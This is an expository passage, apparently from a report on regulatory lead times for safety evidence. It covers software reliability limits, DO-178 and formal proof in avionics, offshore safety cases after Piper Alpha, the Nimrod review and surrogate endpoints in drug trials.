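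Suppose a program runs for n hours without failing. If its true failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If a program runs for n hours without failing, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour, because a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The test alone does not support a tighter bound at that confidence. After a thousand hours without failure, the bound is 3 in 1,000 per hour, so the program might still fail about once every two weeks of continuous running.

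A tester needs three billion hours without failure to support a bound of one failure per billion hours. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. The test must also resemble real flight. If the program fails and someone fixes it, the fix may introduce a new fault, so the earlier hours without failure no longer count in full.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar result at NASA for a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. They calculated that a program that just met this target would have an expected running time of more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but they thought cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

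Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. For a tester with no initial opinion, the chance that a program will run another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, is t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. The tester would have to see a billion failure-free hours to have even a 50% chance of a billion more. A tester who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable needs much less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief.

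Engineers had hoped to get around these numbers in at least two ways. One was to watch a program improve as its developers removed bugs and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

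The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This has the same problem as the reactor pumps that share a careless technician. Experiments found that independently written programs often fail together, partly because an input that confuses one team is likely to confuse another. The extra versions help, but much less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

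### DO-178, 1980 to 1992

According to Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, RTCA set up a committee on avionics software in May 1980. RTCA is an American non-profit that advises the government. It worked with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and published the resulting guidance, DO-178, 20 months later, in January 1982.

DO-178 let companies get software approved by showing that they had followed good practice in developing and checking it, without measuring a failure rate. Evidence about how a product was made is called process evidence, and a test result or a proof about the finished program is called product evidence. DO-178 and its successors use both, but the product evidence falls far short of showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion, so the rest of the confidence has to come from the process.

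The committee finished quickly partly because its guidance left so much out. It collected best practices and told applicants to meet their intent, without setting specific objectives or explaining how to achieve them. It divided software into only three classes: critical, essential and non-essential. The guidance connected software checks to federal regulations, which gave companies and officials a common basis for discussion. But users soon agreed that the guidance needed revision, because it did not discuss the development process or make clear what the authorities wanted to see.

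RTCA published the first rewrite, DO-178A, in 1985, with rigorous requirements for the process and its documentation. By then many companies were producing avionics software for the first time, and they did not know how to meet them. Elliott, a Boeing engineer, recalls that entire projects failed because applicants and certification authorities misunderstood each other. Authorities in different regions also applied the guidance differently.

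Work on a second rewrite began in the summer of 1989, and RTCA issued DO-178B in December 1992. This version lasted nearly 20 years. The general approach had therefore won acceptance in under two years, but people needed another decade to write it down in a form that companies and regulators could apply consistently.

### Levels and requirements-based tests

Under DO-178B, a company first works out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. This determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet.

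| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: may cause a crash | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: may cause serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major: significant, but nobody dies | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: noticeable, such as a forced change of route | No fixed figure | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

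Typical objectives are that requirements are accurate and consistent, that code complies with them, and that developers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Someone independent of the development team must check some of the objectives, and more of them at the higher levels.

In requirements-based testing, the tester writes the tests and their expected results from the requirements, not the code. Developers first refine broad requirements for the software into a detailed, "low-level" requirement for each small part. Tests then check each requirement with both normal and abnormal inputs. Finally, the tester measures how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and may do something unexpected.

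At Level A, the tests must also meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are spinning or a backup sensor confirms landing. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

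This system depends on people writing requirements detailed enough to account for every branch of the code, but machine-learned software has no such requirements.

### Does a good process make safe software?

Software at Level A has to fail 100 times less often than software at Level B, yet its developer only has to meet one more objective and have more of the work checked independently. The objectives all concern whether the software is correct, not how often it fails. The latest version of the standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

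Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good process could fill the gap. Suppose a development method has produced n programs, all of which proved reliable enough. For an observer who began with no opinion, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-12 chance that the next program will not be reliable enough. Even this assumes that the next program is similar to the previous ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

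The safety record looks much better than this argument would suggest. In 2011 Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The main fault was in the requirements the designers had set for the software.

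Rushby nevertheless concluded that nobody knows exactly how well the approach works, or why. He thought the rules were sound and that companies followed them diligently, but he also listed several reasons for the good safety record that have little to do with the text of DO-178B. Investigators study every accident and incident thoroughly. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so lessons from one generation apply to the next. A few experienced companies build most of the systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus have supervised their suppliers closely. The FAA also relies on approved engineers who work for the companies and know the software well, though this creates an obvious conflict of interest. If these conditions explain much of the record, another industry could copy the rules and get worse results. Rushby worried that outsourcing software to firms without a tradition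 of safety was weakening these conditions in aviation itself.

He also offered a way to connect correctness with failure rates. The idea, which he credits to earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that good process gives a reason to believe a program may be "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. If it is imperfect, it may still fail only rarely. Therefore:

chance of failure ≤ chance of imperfection × chance of failure if imperfect

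Regulators can concentrate on either factor. Nuclear regulators assume that the software of a reactor protection system is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so assurance depends entirely on showing that the program is probably perfect.

Rushby roughly estimated that recent aircraft software failed around once in 10 million hours, or more often, because several serious incidents had involved software with far less than a billion hours of use. Aircraft makers also test complete systems heavily, which might show that even an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000, which is far from one in a billion but would still be impressive. By Littlewood and Strigini's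 formula, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see about 10,000 similar successes before expecting the next program to have so low a chance of imperfection.

### From Hoare's logic to Airbus

A more direct approach is to prove that a program cannot do the wrong thing. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for reasoning about programs. Its basic statement is that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another will hold afterwards. In 1976 Edsger Dijkstra described how to work backwards through the code from the desired result to the weakest condition that guarantees it. Engineers call these techniques formal methods.

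Consider an invented function that limits how far a rudder can turn. It receives a requested angle r and returns 25 degrees if r is more than 25, −25 if r is less than −25, and r itself otherwise. The requirement is that the result always lies between −25 and 25. To prove it, a tool examines each of the three paths through the code:

- If r is above 25, the result is 25, which is within the limits.
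- If r is below −25, the result is −25, which is within the limits.
- Otherwise the result is r, which must be within the limits because neither of the first two conditions was true.

The proof covers every possible value of r, while a tester could try −40, 0 and 40 and reasonably expect other values to work. The difference hardly matters for a function this small, but real functions can have more combinations of inputs than anyone could test.

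Airbus first published results from using proof on avionics software in 1999, thirty years after Hoare's paper. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes those results as "just an idea plus some experimental results". Airbus began moving formal tools from its researchers to its avionics teams in 2001, and from 2002 it used one called Caveat to prove properties of C programs.

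Airbus calls this use of Caveat "unit proof" because it deals with one C function at a time. During detailed design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement in Caveat's formal language. Once a programmer has written the function, Caveat computes the conditions that must be true for the code to meet the requirement. Its theorem prover then tries to prove them. If it fails, an engineer can guide the proof one step at a time, while Caveat checks that each step is valid.

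### What a unit proof leaves open

The first gap is that a proof covers all inputs for the stated properties but does not show that those properties are sufficient. A rudder function that always returned zero would also keep the angle between −25 and 25, so it would pass the proof and leave the pilot without a working rudder. The engineer needs to state further properties, for example that the result equals the request whenever the request is within the limits.

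The requirements may also be wrong. A 25-degree limit might be safe at low speed but break the tail at cruising speed, and Caveat would still confirm that the code enforces it. Rushby reports that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

Interfaces between functions are another weak point. When one function calls another, Caveat replaces the called function with a simplified stand-in. If one part of the program sends the rudder request in tenths of a degree and another reads it in degrees, both functions may meet their own requirements and still turn the rudder ten times too far. In 2009 Airbus was developing an "integration proof" to cover groups of functions together, but Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove an entire avionics program against its requirements.

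The proof applies to the C code, so a bug in the compiler, which translates that code into instructions for the aircraft's computer, could also invalidate it. So could operations with no defined result in C, such as division by zero. Airbus used or evaluated other tools for these problems, including a static analyser called Astrée, which can show that a complete program contains no such operations. Tests on the real hardware are still necessary, and they often reveal hardware faults.

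Littlewood and Strigini anticipated much of this in 1993. They expected better techniques to reduce mistakes in proofs, but not to remove the other difficulty, that a proof concerns a formal description and not the product in the real world.

### Credit on the A380

DO-178B already named formal methods as a possible "alternative method" in 1992, but applicants had to persuade the certification authority in each case. They had to show that the alternative met the intent of an objective, and most objectives did not state their intent. Rushby finds three plausible intents in the Level A coverage criterion alone: thorough testing, detailed requirements and the discovery of unreachable code. Many other objectives used the word "test", which made it hard to argue that a proof would satisfy them.

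Airbus wanted "certification credit" for its proofs, so that it could omit the tests they replaced. It got this credit for unit proof on the A380 airliner, which received its type certificate in December 2006. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, confirms that Caveat replaced unit testing of low-level requirements on the A380.

The authorities had to be able to trust Caveat, so Airbus qualified the tool by running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results. The authorities also needed a substitute for measuring how much of the code the tests had exercised. Airbus used formal proof and human review to argue that its set of properties was complete. This addresses the always-zero rudder, but a reviewer would still need some expertise to judge whether the argument succeeded.

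Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, says persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Other companies also complained to RTCA and EUROCAE about the difficulty of getting credit. One wrote that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project and no well-documented process for getting a proof through certification. The company wanted regulators only to explain what to do if proof came up, not to recommend it. Standards in other industries already recognised formal methods by then.

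### The DO-333 supplement

In March 2005 a joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE met to begin updating DO-178B. Its subgroup on formal methods had members from aircraft makers, tool vendors, research bodies, the FAA and the FAA's European counterpart. They included several of the Airbus engineers and researchers who had struggled to get certification credit for unit proof, and who now helped write the conditions for granting it.

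Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), explain the conditions the subgroup proposed. The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. If the proof applies to source code, the developer must show that the property survives translation into the code that runs on the aircraft. Since test coverage means little for a proof, the developer must instead show four things:

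- The proof covers each requirement completely, and someone has verified every assumption behind it.
- The set of requirements is complete for the intended functions.
- No output depends on an input in a way the requirements did not intend.
- The code contains no unidentified dead or deactivated parts.

Some testing remains mandatory, and testing is still the main way to check the code that runs on the aircraft. A company can choose how much proof to use within these limits.

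The formal model also has to be "conservative", which means that anything true of the simplified model is also true of the real software. Joyce, who belonged to the subgroup, gives the example of a controller for an electrical power source. One input turns the power on, another turns it off, and a third can also turn it on. An engineer who left the third input out of the model could prove that the power stays off until the first input arrives, which is false of the real system. A conservative model would allow for the power coming back on at any time.

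Joyce still had worries about the supplement. He did not know what objective evidence a company should give an authority to show that its method was sound, or how it could demonstrate that a model was conservative. He also doubted that existing tools could practically detect unintended functions in the code. If they could not, a company might have to do nearly as much testing as before, which would remove much of the reason for using proof. He attributed these gaps to the subgroup's wish to accommodate every kind of formal method, including ones that did not yet exist.

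The committee approved the formal methods supplement in 2010, but planned to publish it with DO-178C and the other supplements. Problems with the supplement on model-based development were still delaying the package that November. RTCA issued the formal methods supplement, DO-333, on 13 December 2011. The FAA recognised the new documents in a circular of 19 July 2013. Its replacement, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes them as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one.

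### The object-oriented handbook

An earlier attempt to bring a new software technique into aviation had stalled. In object-oriented programming, developers organise a program into classes, and new classes can inherit code and behaviour from old ones. Airlines' suppliers wanted to save money by reusing code this way, but DO-178B had no guidance on it. In 2000 NASA, BF Goodrich, Boeing and others began work on a handbook of best practices. According to Elliott, they discontinued it in 2005.

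Elliott illustrates the technical problem, which was real, with a hypothetical class that controls speed. Its designers guarantee that the speed is never zero after a positive adjustment, so another part of the program can safely divide distance by speed to calculate the time remaining. Someone then derives a new class from it, but the new class sets its own speed and ignores the adjustment command. When the rest of the program sends that command, the speed stays at zero and the division fails. Tests of the original class would not have revealed the problem.

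The committee that wrote DO-178C inherited the subject and at first planned to correct and expand the handbook. Elliott says this led to "substantial discord", and after two years the subgroup had made little progress. New members with a background in programming-language theory abandoned the handbook and started again from the principle that anything one can prove about objects of a class should also hold for objects of any class derived from it. The speed controller breaks this principle. The committee approved the main text of the new supplement in October 2009, and RTCA published it alongside DO-333.

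The handbook was an attempt to list good practices for a technique that still lacked an agreed test of correct use. Once the new group had such a test, it moved fairly quickly, although Elliott was still reporting attacks on its work in 2011.

### Dating the two stories

| Milestone | Development evidence under DO-178 | Proof in place of unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | No single event | 1999 (research results) or 2002 (operational use) |
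| First use | Not clearly dated | 2006, A380 |
| Recognition | 1982 | 2013 |
| Quality standard | 1982, rewritten in 1985 and 1992 | 2011, DO-333 |
| Requirement | Never formally | Never |

The 20 months for DO-178 measure only how long a committee took to write the guidance, so they are not a lead time in the usual sense. Reviews and tests were familiar before 1980, so nobody had to demonstrate a new technique. The new step was to accept them in place of a failure rate that nobody could measure, and the alternative would have been to keep such software off aircraft. Even now, companies do not strictly have to follow DO-178, but Brown and colleagues call it the primary means of getting approval.

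The lead time for proof is 14 years if the 1999 results count as the demonstration. But those results were experimental, and a demonstration should cover a real system at full scope. Operational use in 2002 is probably a better starting point, which makes the lead time 11 years. Counting from Hoare's paper would give 44 years, but most of that time went into making the method practical for industrial programs.

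In 1992, before any Airbus demonstration, DO-178B named formal methods as a possible alternative, which could also be counted as recognition. But a company that relied on this clause still had to make its own general case for proof, as Airbus found.

Committee work and publication took up most of the 11 years. The committee began three years after Caveat entered use, needed about five years to agree on the supplement, and waited at least another year for the rest of the package. The FAA then took 19 months to recognise it. Some of the committee's time was useful, since the subgroup had to decide what should replace test coverage, but the wait for unrelated supplements did not improve the evidence for proof.

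### Use since 2013

Recognition did not lead to rapid adoption. Moy wrote in February 2017 that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, which he attributed to a lack of general agreement about how to apply it. He was a product manager at AdaCore, which sells formal verification tools, so he had a reason to present this as a problem his company could solve, but little reason to understate how many customers used proof.

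NASA had also expected companies to need more help. In 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to do the study that produced *DO-333 Case Studies*. The engineers applied three kinds of formal method to an example flight guidance system and showed what evidence each could supply, but they did not attempt a complete certification.

However, *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) had already reported that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation were successfully using proof in the way DO-178C allows. The two accounts may be compatible, because a company could use proof without citing the DO-333 supplement. The FAA's 2017 circular lets companies keep their older DO-178B processes for new software if they meet certain conditions. One is that the agency has already accepted, on a previous project, any formal methods the company uses. A company with that acceptance had less reason to switch to DO-333.

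Even at Airbus, proof had a limited effect at first. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues explain in *Formalise to automate* (2018) that engineers still wrote most designs informally, so they had to do extra work before a tool could prove anything. NASA researchers Johnson and Butler had anticipated this difficulty in *Design for Validation*, arguing that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. Airbus therefore created a new process in which engineers write the detailed design in a formal language from the start. Software tools can then turn each requirement into either a proof or a test.

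Airbus turned to mathematical proof mainly to save money. Verification had grown to about 70 per cent of the cost of developing avionics software, and the company hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by three-quarters. Programming errors were already rare in service, so proof was more useful as a cheaper substitute for unit tests than as a way to prevent the remaining failures.

By January 2020 Airbus required the new process for all avionics software it developed in-house. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, report that about 60 developers had used it on three products. They had proved 98.5 per cent of 3,315 C functions and tested the remaining 50 or so. Only 2.3 per cent of the functions needed an engineer to help finish a proof. Airbus also used a formally verified compiler, which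 removes most of the doubt about whether the code that runs on the aircraft behaves as the C code does. The certification authority accepted Airbus's plans. These are Airbus's own figures from its first three projects, and they show that proof had become routine at one manufacturer, but not how far it had spread to others.

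## Safety cases for offshore oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. By November 1992 the government had made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in British waters. This took a little over four years, much less than PRA or software proof needed. But other industries had long used safety cases, so the offshore regulator had existing practice to draw on.

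### The Cullen inquiry

The disaster began when workers restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The fire became far worse when it burst the pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms.

A week later the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge. He found that government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, only weeks before the explosion, and had missed several obvious faults. In his report of 12 November 1990, he called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The inspectorate was short of staff and had poor guidance, but Cullen did not think more inspections of the same kind would be enough. He doubted such inspections could ever show whether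 an operator was managing safety well.

The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production, and Energy Voice notes that some people considered this a conflict of interest. Cullen recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. According to later HSE guidance, his central recommendation was that every operator should write a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. Hansard (1990) records that the Cabinet had accepted all 106 of his recommendations by 20 December.

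The industry offered little resistance. Its trade association had proposed formal safety assessments and a single regulator to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*.

### What an operator had to submit

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required an operator to have separate safety cases for designing, running and abandoning a new fixed platform. Owners of mobile drilling rigs also needed a safety case. The case for running a platform had to describe the structure, its pipelines and the work done there, give the maximum number of people aboard, and explain how the operator would detect hazards and protect people from them. It also had to list any remedial work still to be done.

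According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the operator then had to demonstrate that its management systems were adequate. It also had to demonstrate that it had reduced the risk of major accidents to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable", or had plans to do so. In British law, risk is roughly at that level when any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

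Part of the demonstration had to be numerical. A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) works much as a PRA does, but offshore its main result was the yearly chance that a worker would die. For one steel production platform dating from 1978, the operator put this chance at 3.9 in 1,000. The platform held 155 people, and HSE doubled the number to include those on leave ashore. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths:

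310 × 0.0039 ≈ 1.2 deaths a year

The operator calculated that its planned improvements would cut each worker's risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 deaths a year for the whole crew. Figures like these let a company compare possible improvements. Many managers told HSE's researchers that QRA had helped them rank risks and find new ones, but some doubted the value of the overall totals. QRA was often the only part of the safety case that a company hired outsiders to write.

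### What acceptance meant

All regulations except one, on notifying HSE of work on wells, took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their cases, and after 30 November 1995 they could not legally operate without HSE's acceptance. HSE says it received all 216 cases by the first deadline. (*Oil & Gas Journal's U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* gives the total as 215, one of which came from Norway a day late.)

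HSE's assessors raised their concerns in "issue notes". A Level 1 note meant the operator had to resolve the problem before HSE would accept the case, and a Level 2 note meant the problem might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995 the assessors had issued 13 notes at Level 1 and 575 at Level 2, and operators had resolved all but 43 of them. A case manager then made a recommendation, and senior HSE managers decided whether to accept the case.

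Some issue notes had substantial effects. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. After HSE objected that the owner of a drilling rig had not shown the risks to be tolerable, the owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. But in a sample of cases HSE analysed, only about 10 per cent of issue notes led to tangible improvements, while the rest produced clarifications or extra information. HSE argues that companies had already fixed many problems because they expected scrutiny, which is plausible but hard to measure.

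HSE had accepted 89 cases by the end of March 1995 and refused none. It was behind schedule, with eight months left to deal with more than half of the total, and the number of acceptances was one of its main measures of progress. This gave it some incentive to be lenient, although the rig owner's withdrawal shows that it was not always lenient.

Britain also required the method before reviewers had an agreed quality standard for much of what they were reading. Operators had to provide a "suitable and sufficient" QRA, but in 1995 HSE was still asking industry bodies to write guidance on what this meant for drilling rigs. There were no meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detection either.

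### An imported method

British nuclear regulators had used safety cases since 1965. Norway had asked for risk calculations in the design of new offshore platforms since 1981, and in 1984 Britain began requiring written safety reports from the most hazardous onshore chemical sites. The Department of Energy still had not adopted the approach offshore before Piper Alpha.

| Starting point | Year | Years until the 1992 regulations |
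|---|---|---|
| British nuclear safety cases | 1965 | 27 |
| Norwegian risk calculations for platforms | 1981 | 11 |
| British safety reports for onshore sites | 1984 | 8 |
| Piper Alpha | 1988 | 4 |

British regulators recognized safety cases and required them at the same time, in the 1992 regulations. The lead time is 27 years if the nuclear safety cases count as the demonstration, or 11 years if the demonstration has to involve offshore platforms. Neither figure is quite comparable to the 20 years for PRA, because the NRC spent much of that time arguing about whether PRA worked, whereas the British offshore industry mostly was not considering safety cases at all.

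The four years after the accident are not a lead time in the usual sense, because the accident provided no evidence that safety cases would work better than the old inspections. It was good evidence that those inspections had failed, and it gave the government a strong reason to act. The government also had a method available that other regulators had already tried. Without one, it would have had to wait or require something untested.

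### Did the platforms become safer?

The best numbers come from 13 installations whose safety cases estimated risk before and after planned improvements. HSE added up the estimates and got 4 expected deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after, a fall of about 70 per cent. These were the companies' own predictions, not accident counts. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons.

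The starting figure also looks high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the figure implies about 50 deaths a year across the industry. Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* counts 400 deaths in 25 years, or 16 a year, even including Piper Alpha. The sample contained some of the oldest and most dangerous platforms, which may explain the gap. But if the companies overestimated the original risk, they probably overestimated the reduction too.

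HSE also hired researchers from Aberdeen University to survey the industry. Of the 21 companies whose managers they interviewed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. Among 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, though over a fifth thought HSE wrote the cases. The survey is decent evidence that attitudes changed but weak evidence that there were fewer accidents.

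Much else changed after 1988. Separate rules in 1989 required companies to fit emergency shut-off valves to pipelines, and the industry expected to have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990, two years before the safety case regulations existed. The Aberdeen team estimated that spending prompted by the disaster and Cullen's report would reach £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion by the end of 1995, and attributed only about half of it to the regulations. Even that share is uncertain, because some companies made changes early, knowing the regulations were coming.

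Accident records cannot easily show whether the safety case regulations worked, because disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare. If one had been happening every 25 years on average, the chance of getting through the next 25 years without another would be e^(−1), or 37 per cent, even if the regulations achieved nothing. Lesser injuries are common enough to count, but Peter Wilkinson, who worked for HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, warns that they do not track the risk of a major accident. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* relies instead on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good evidence that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. The evidence on safety culture was more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

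The regime probably made platforms safer, since it made companies look for hazards that some had never examined systematically, but nobody has shown how much safer. It also did not guarantee good maintenance. Woolfson reports that an inspection of Piper Bravo found serious shortfalls, and that by some accounts 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly during a shutdown.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

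On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people aboard. The year before, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had given the Ministry of Defence a finished safety case for the Nimrod.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He described the safety case again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed.

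BAE's staff had listed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft but had not properly assessed it. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, they left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fatal one was both. A careful reader of the list could have seen that the work was unfinished. But the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so people assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

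Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a decade after he recommended safety cases for oil platforms. Railway companies had hired consultants to write their cases, and auditors tended to check whether a company was following its safety case but not whether the case was any good.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objects to the safety-case format itself as well as to its careless use. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and later summarised them in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. In the post, she argues that reviewers share the bias and that regulators cannot realistically have the expertise to judge a different argument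 for every system. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience.

Wilkinson replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He says detailed rules have the same problem, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. Platforms also differ too much for one set of rules to cover them all. He also objects to Leveson's statement, for which she gave no source, that offshore oil had "much higher accident rates" after adopting safety cases. Wilkinson helped develop the offshore regime and is not a neutral judge of it, but he seems right on this last point.

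Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases, but rename them and do the work in-house. He called them "invaluable" when used properly, and his review concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but the same faults on the railways suggest that incompetent safety cases are not rare.

Other specialists accept more of Leveson's criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases at the University of York, reject the claim that companies write them only at the end of development, but agree that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the argument if correct, and to record how they resolved each one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise recommends studying why a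 system might be unsafe.

HSE's records suggest that an independent reviewer can catch some of these faults. Its assessors found "fundamental flaws" in the QRA for one drilling rig, and the owner had to redo much of the work. A reviewer that insisted on resolving open hazards would probably have stopped the Nimrod safety case too. Either a reviewer or a list of defeaters seems less likely to help with a hazard that nobody had thought of, and missing such hazards is also the main weakness of PRA.

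## Substitute measurements in drug approval

To win approval for a new drug, a company has to show that patients who take it do better than those who don't. If the disease kills slowly, counting deaths can take many years. Companies therefore ask regulators to accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. (Evidence that an AI system is aligned would also consist of measurable signs of something nobody can observe directly.)

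The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted some surrogates within about five years and taken longer with others. At least one it relied on in the 1980s proved dangerously misleading.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Researchers in the 1980s often called a measurement a surrogate if it was easy to take and correlated well with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment changes the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true outcome. This requires three things:

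- The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Among patients with the same surrogate readings, those on the drug and those off it must die at the same rate.
- The surrogate predicts the outcome, so that patients with better readings really do live longer.
- The drug's effects on the surrogate do not cancel out, as they might if it improved some patients' readings and worsened others' in a way that left the average risk unchanged.

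In symbols, let λ be the death rate at a given time, S the patient's readings up to then and x the treatment. The first two conditions are:

λ(given S and x) = λ(given S), and λ(given S) ≠ λ

A correlation between readings and survival satisfies only the second condition. Suppose that half of 1,000 untreated heart patients have a good reading on some test and half have a bad one. Over a year, 4 per cent of those with good readings die, as do 12 per cent of those with bad readings. Now suppose that a drug changes 300 of the bad readings to good ones, but is also toxic and adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

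| | Good reading | Bad reading | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 patients, 4% die | 500 patients, 12% die | 20 + 60 = 80 |
| Drug, as the surrogate predicts | 800 patients, 4% die | 200 patients, 12% die | 32 + 24 = 56 |
| Drug, as it really works | 800 patients, 9% die | 200 patients, 17% die | 72 + 34 = 106 |

A company that looked only at the readings would expect the drug to prevent 24 deaths, but the drug actually causes 26. The readings are still correlated with deaths, because patients with good readings die less often than the others, with or without the drug. Prentice's first condition fails because a patient with a good reading has a 4 per cent risk of death off the drug and a 9 per cent risk on it.

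Test results can be misleading in this way even if the drug is harmless. If the test detects a symptom of the disease and the drug only hides that symptom, the 300 patients still have a 12 per cent risk and the number of deaths stays at 80.

A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, researchers comparing educational programmes to prevent lung cancer might reasonably measure how much people smoke, but that measure would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who carry on smoking.

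Prentice's conditions can also conflict. He considered using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women who don't meet it have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that the risk among women who do meet it doesn't depend on whether they were screened.

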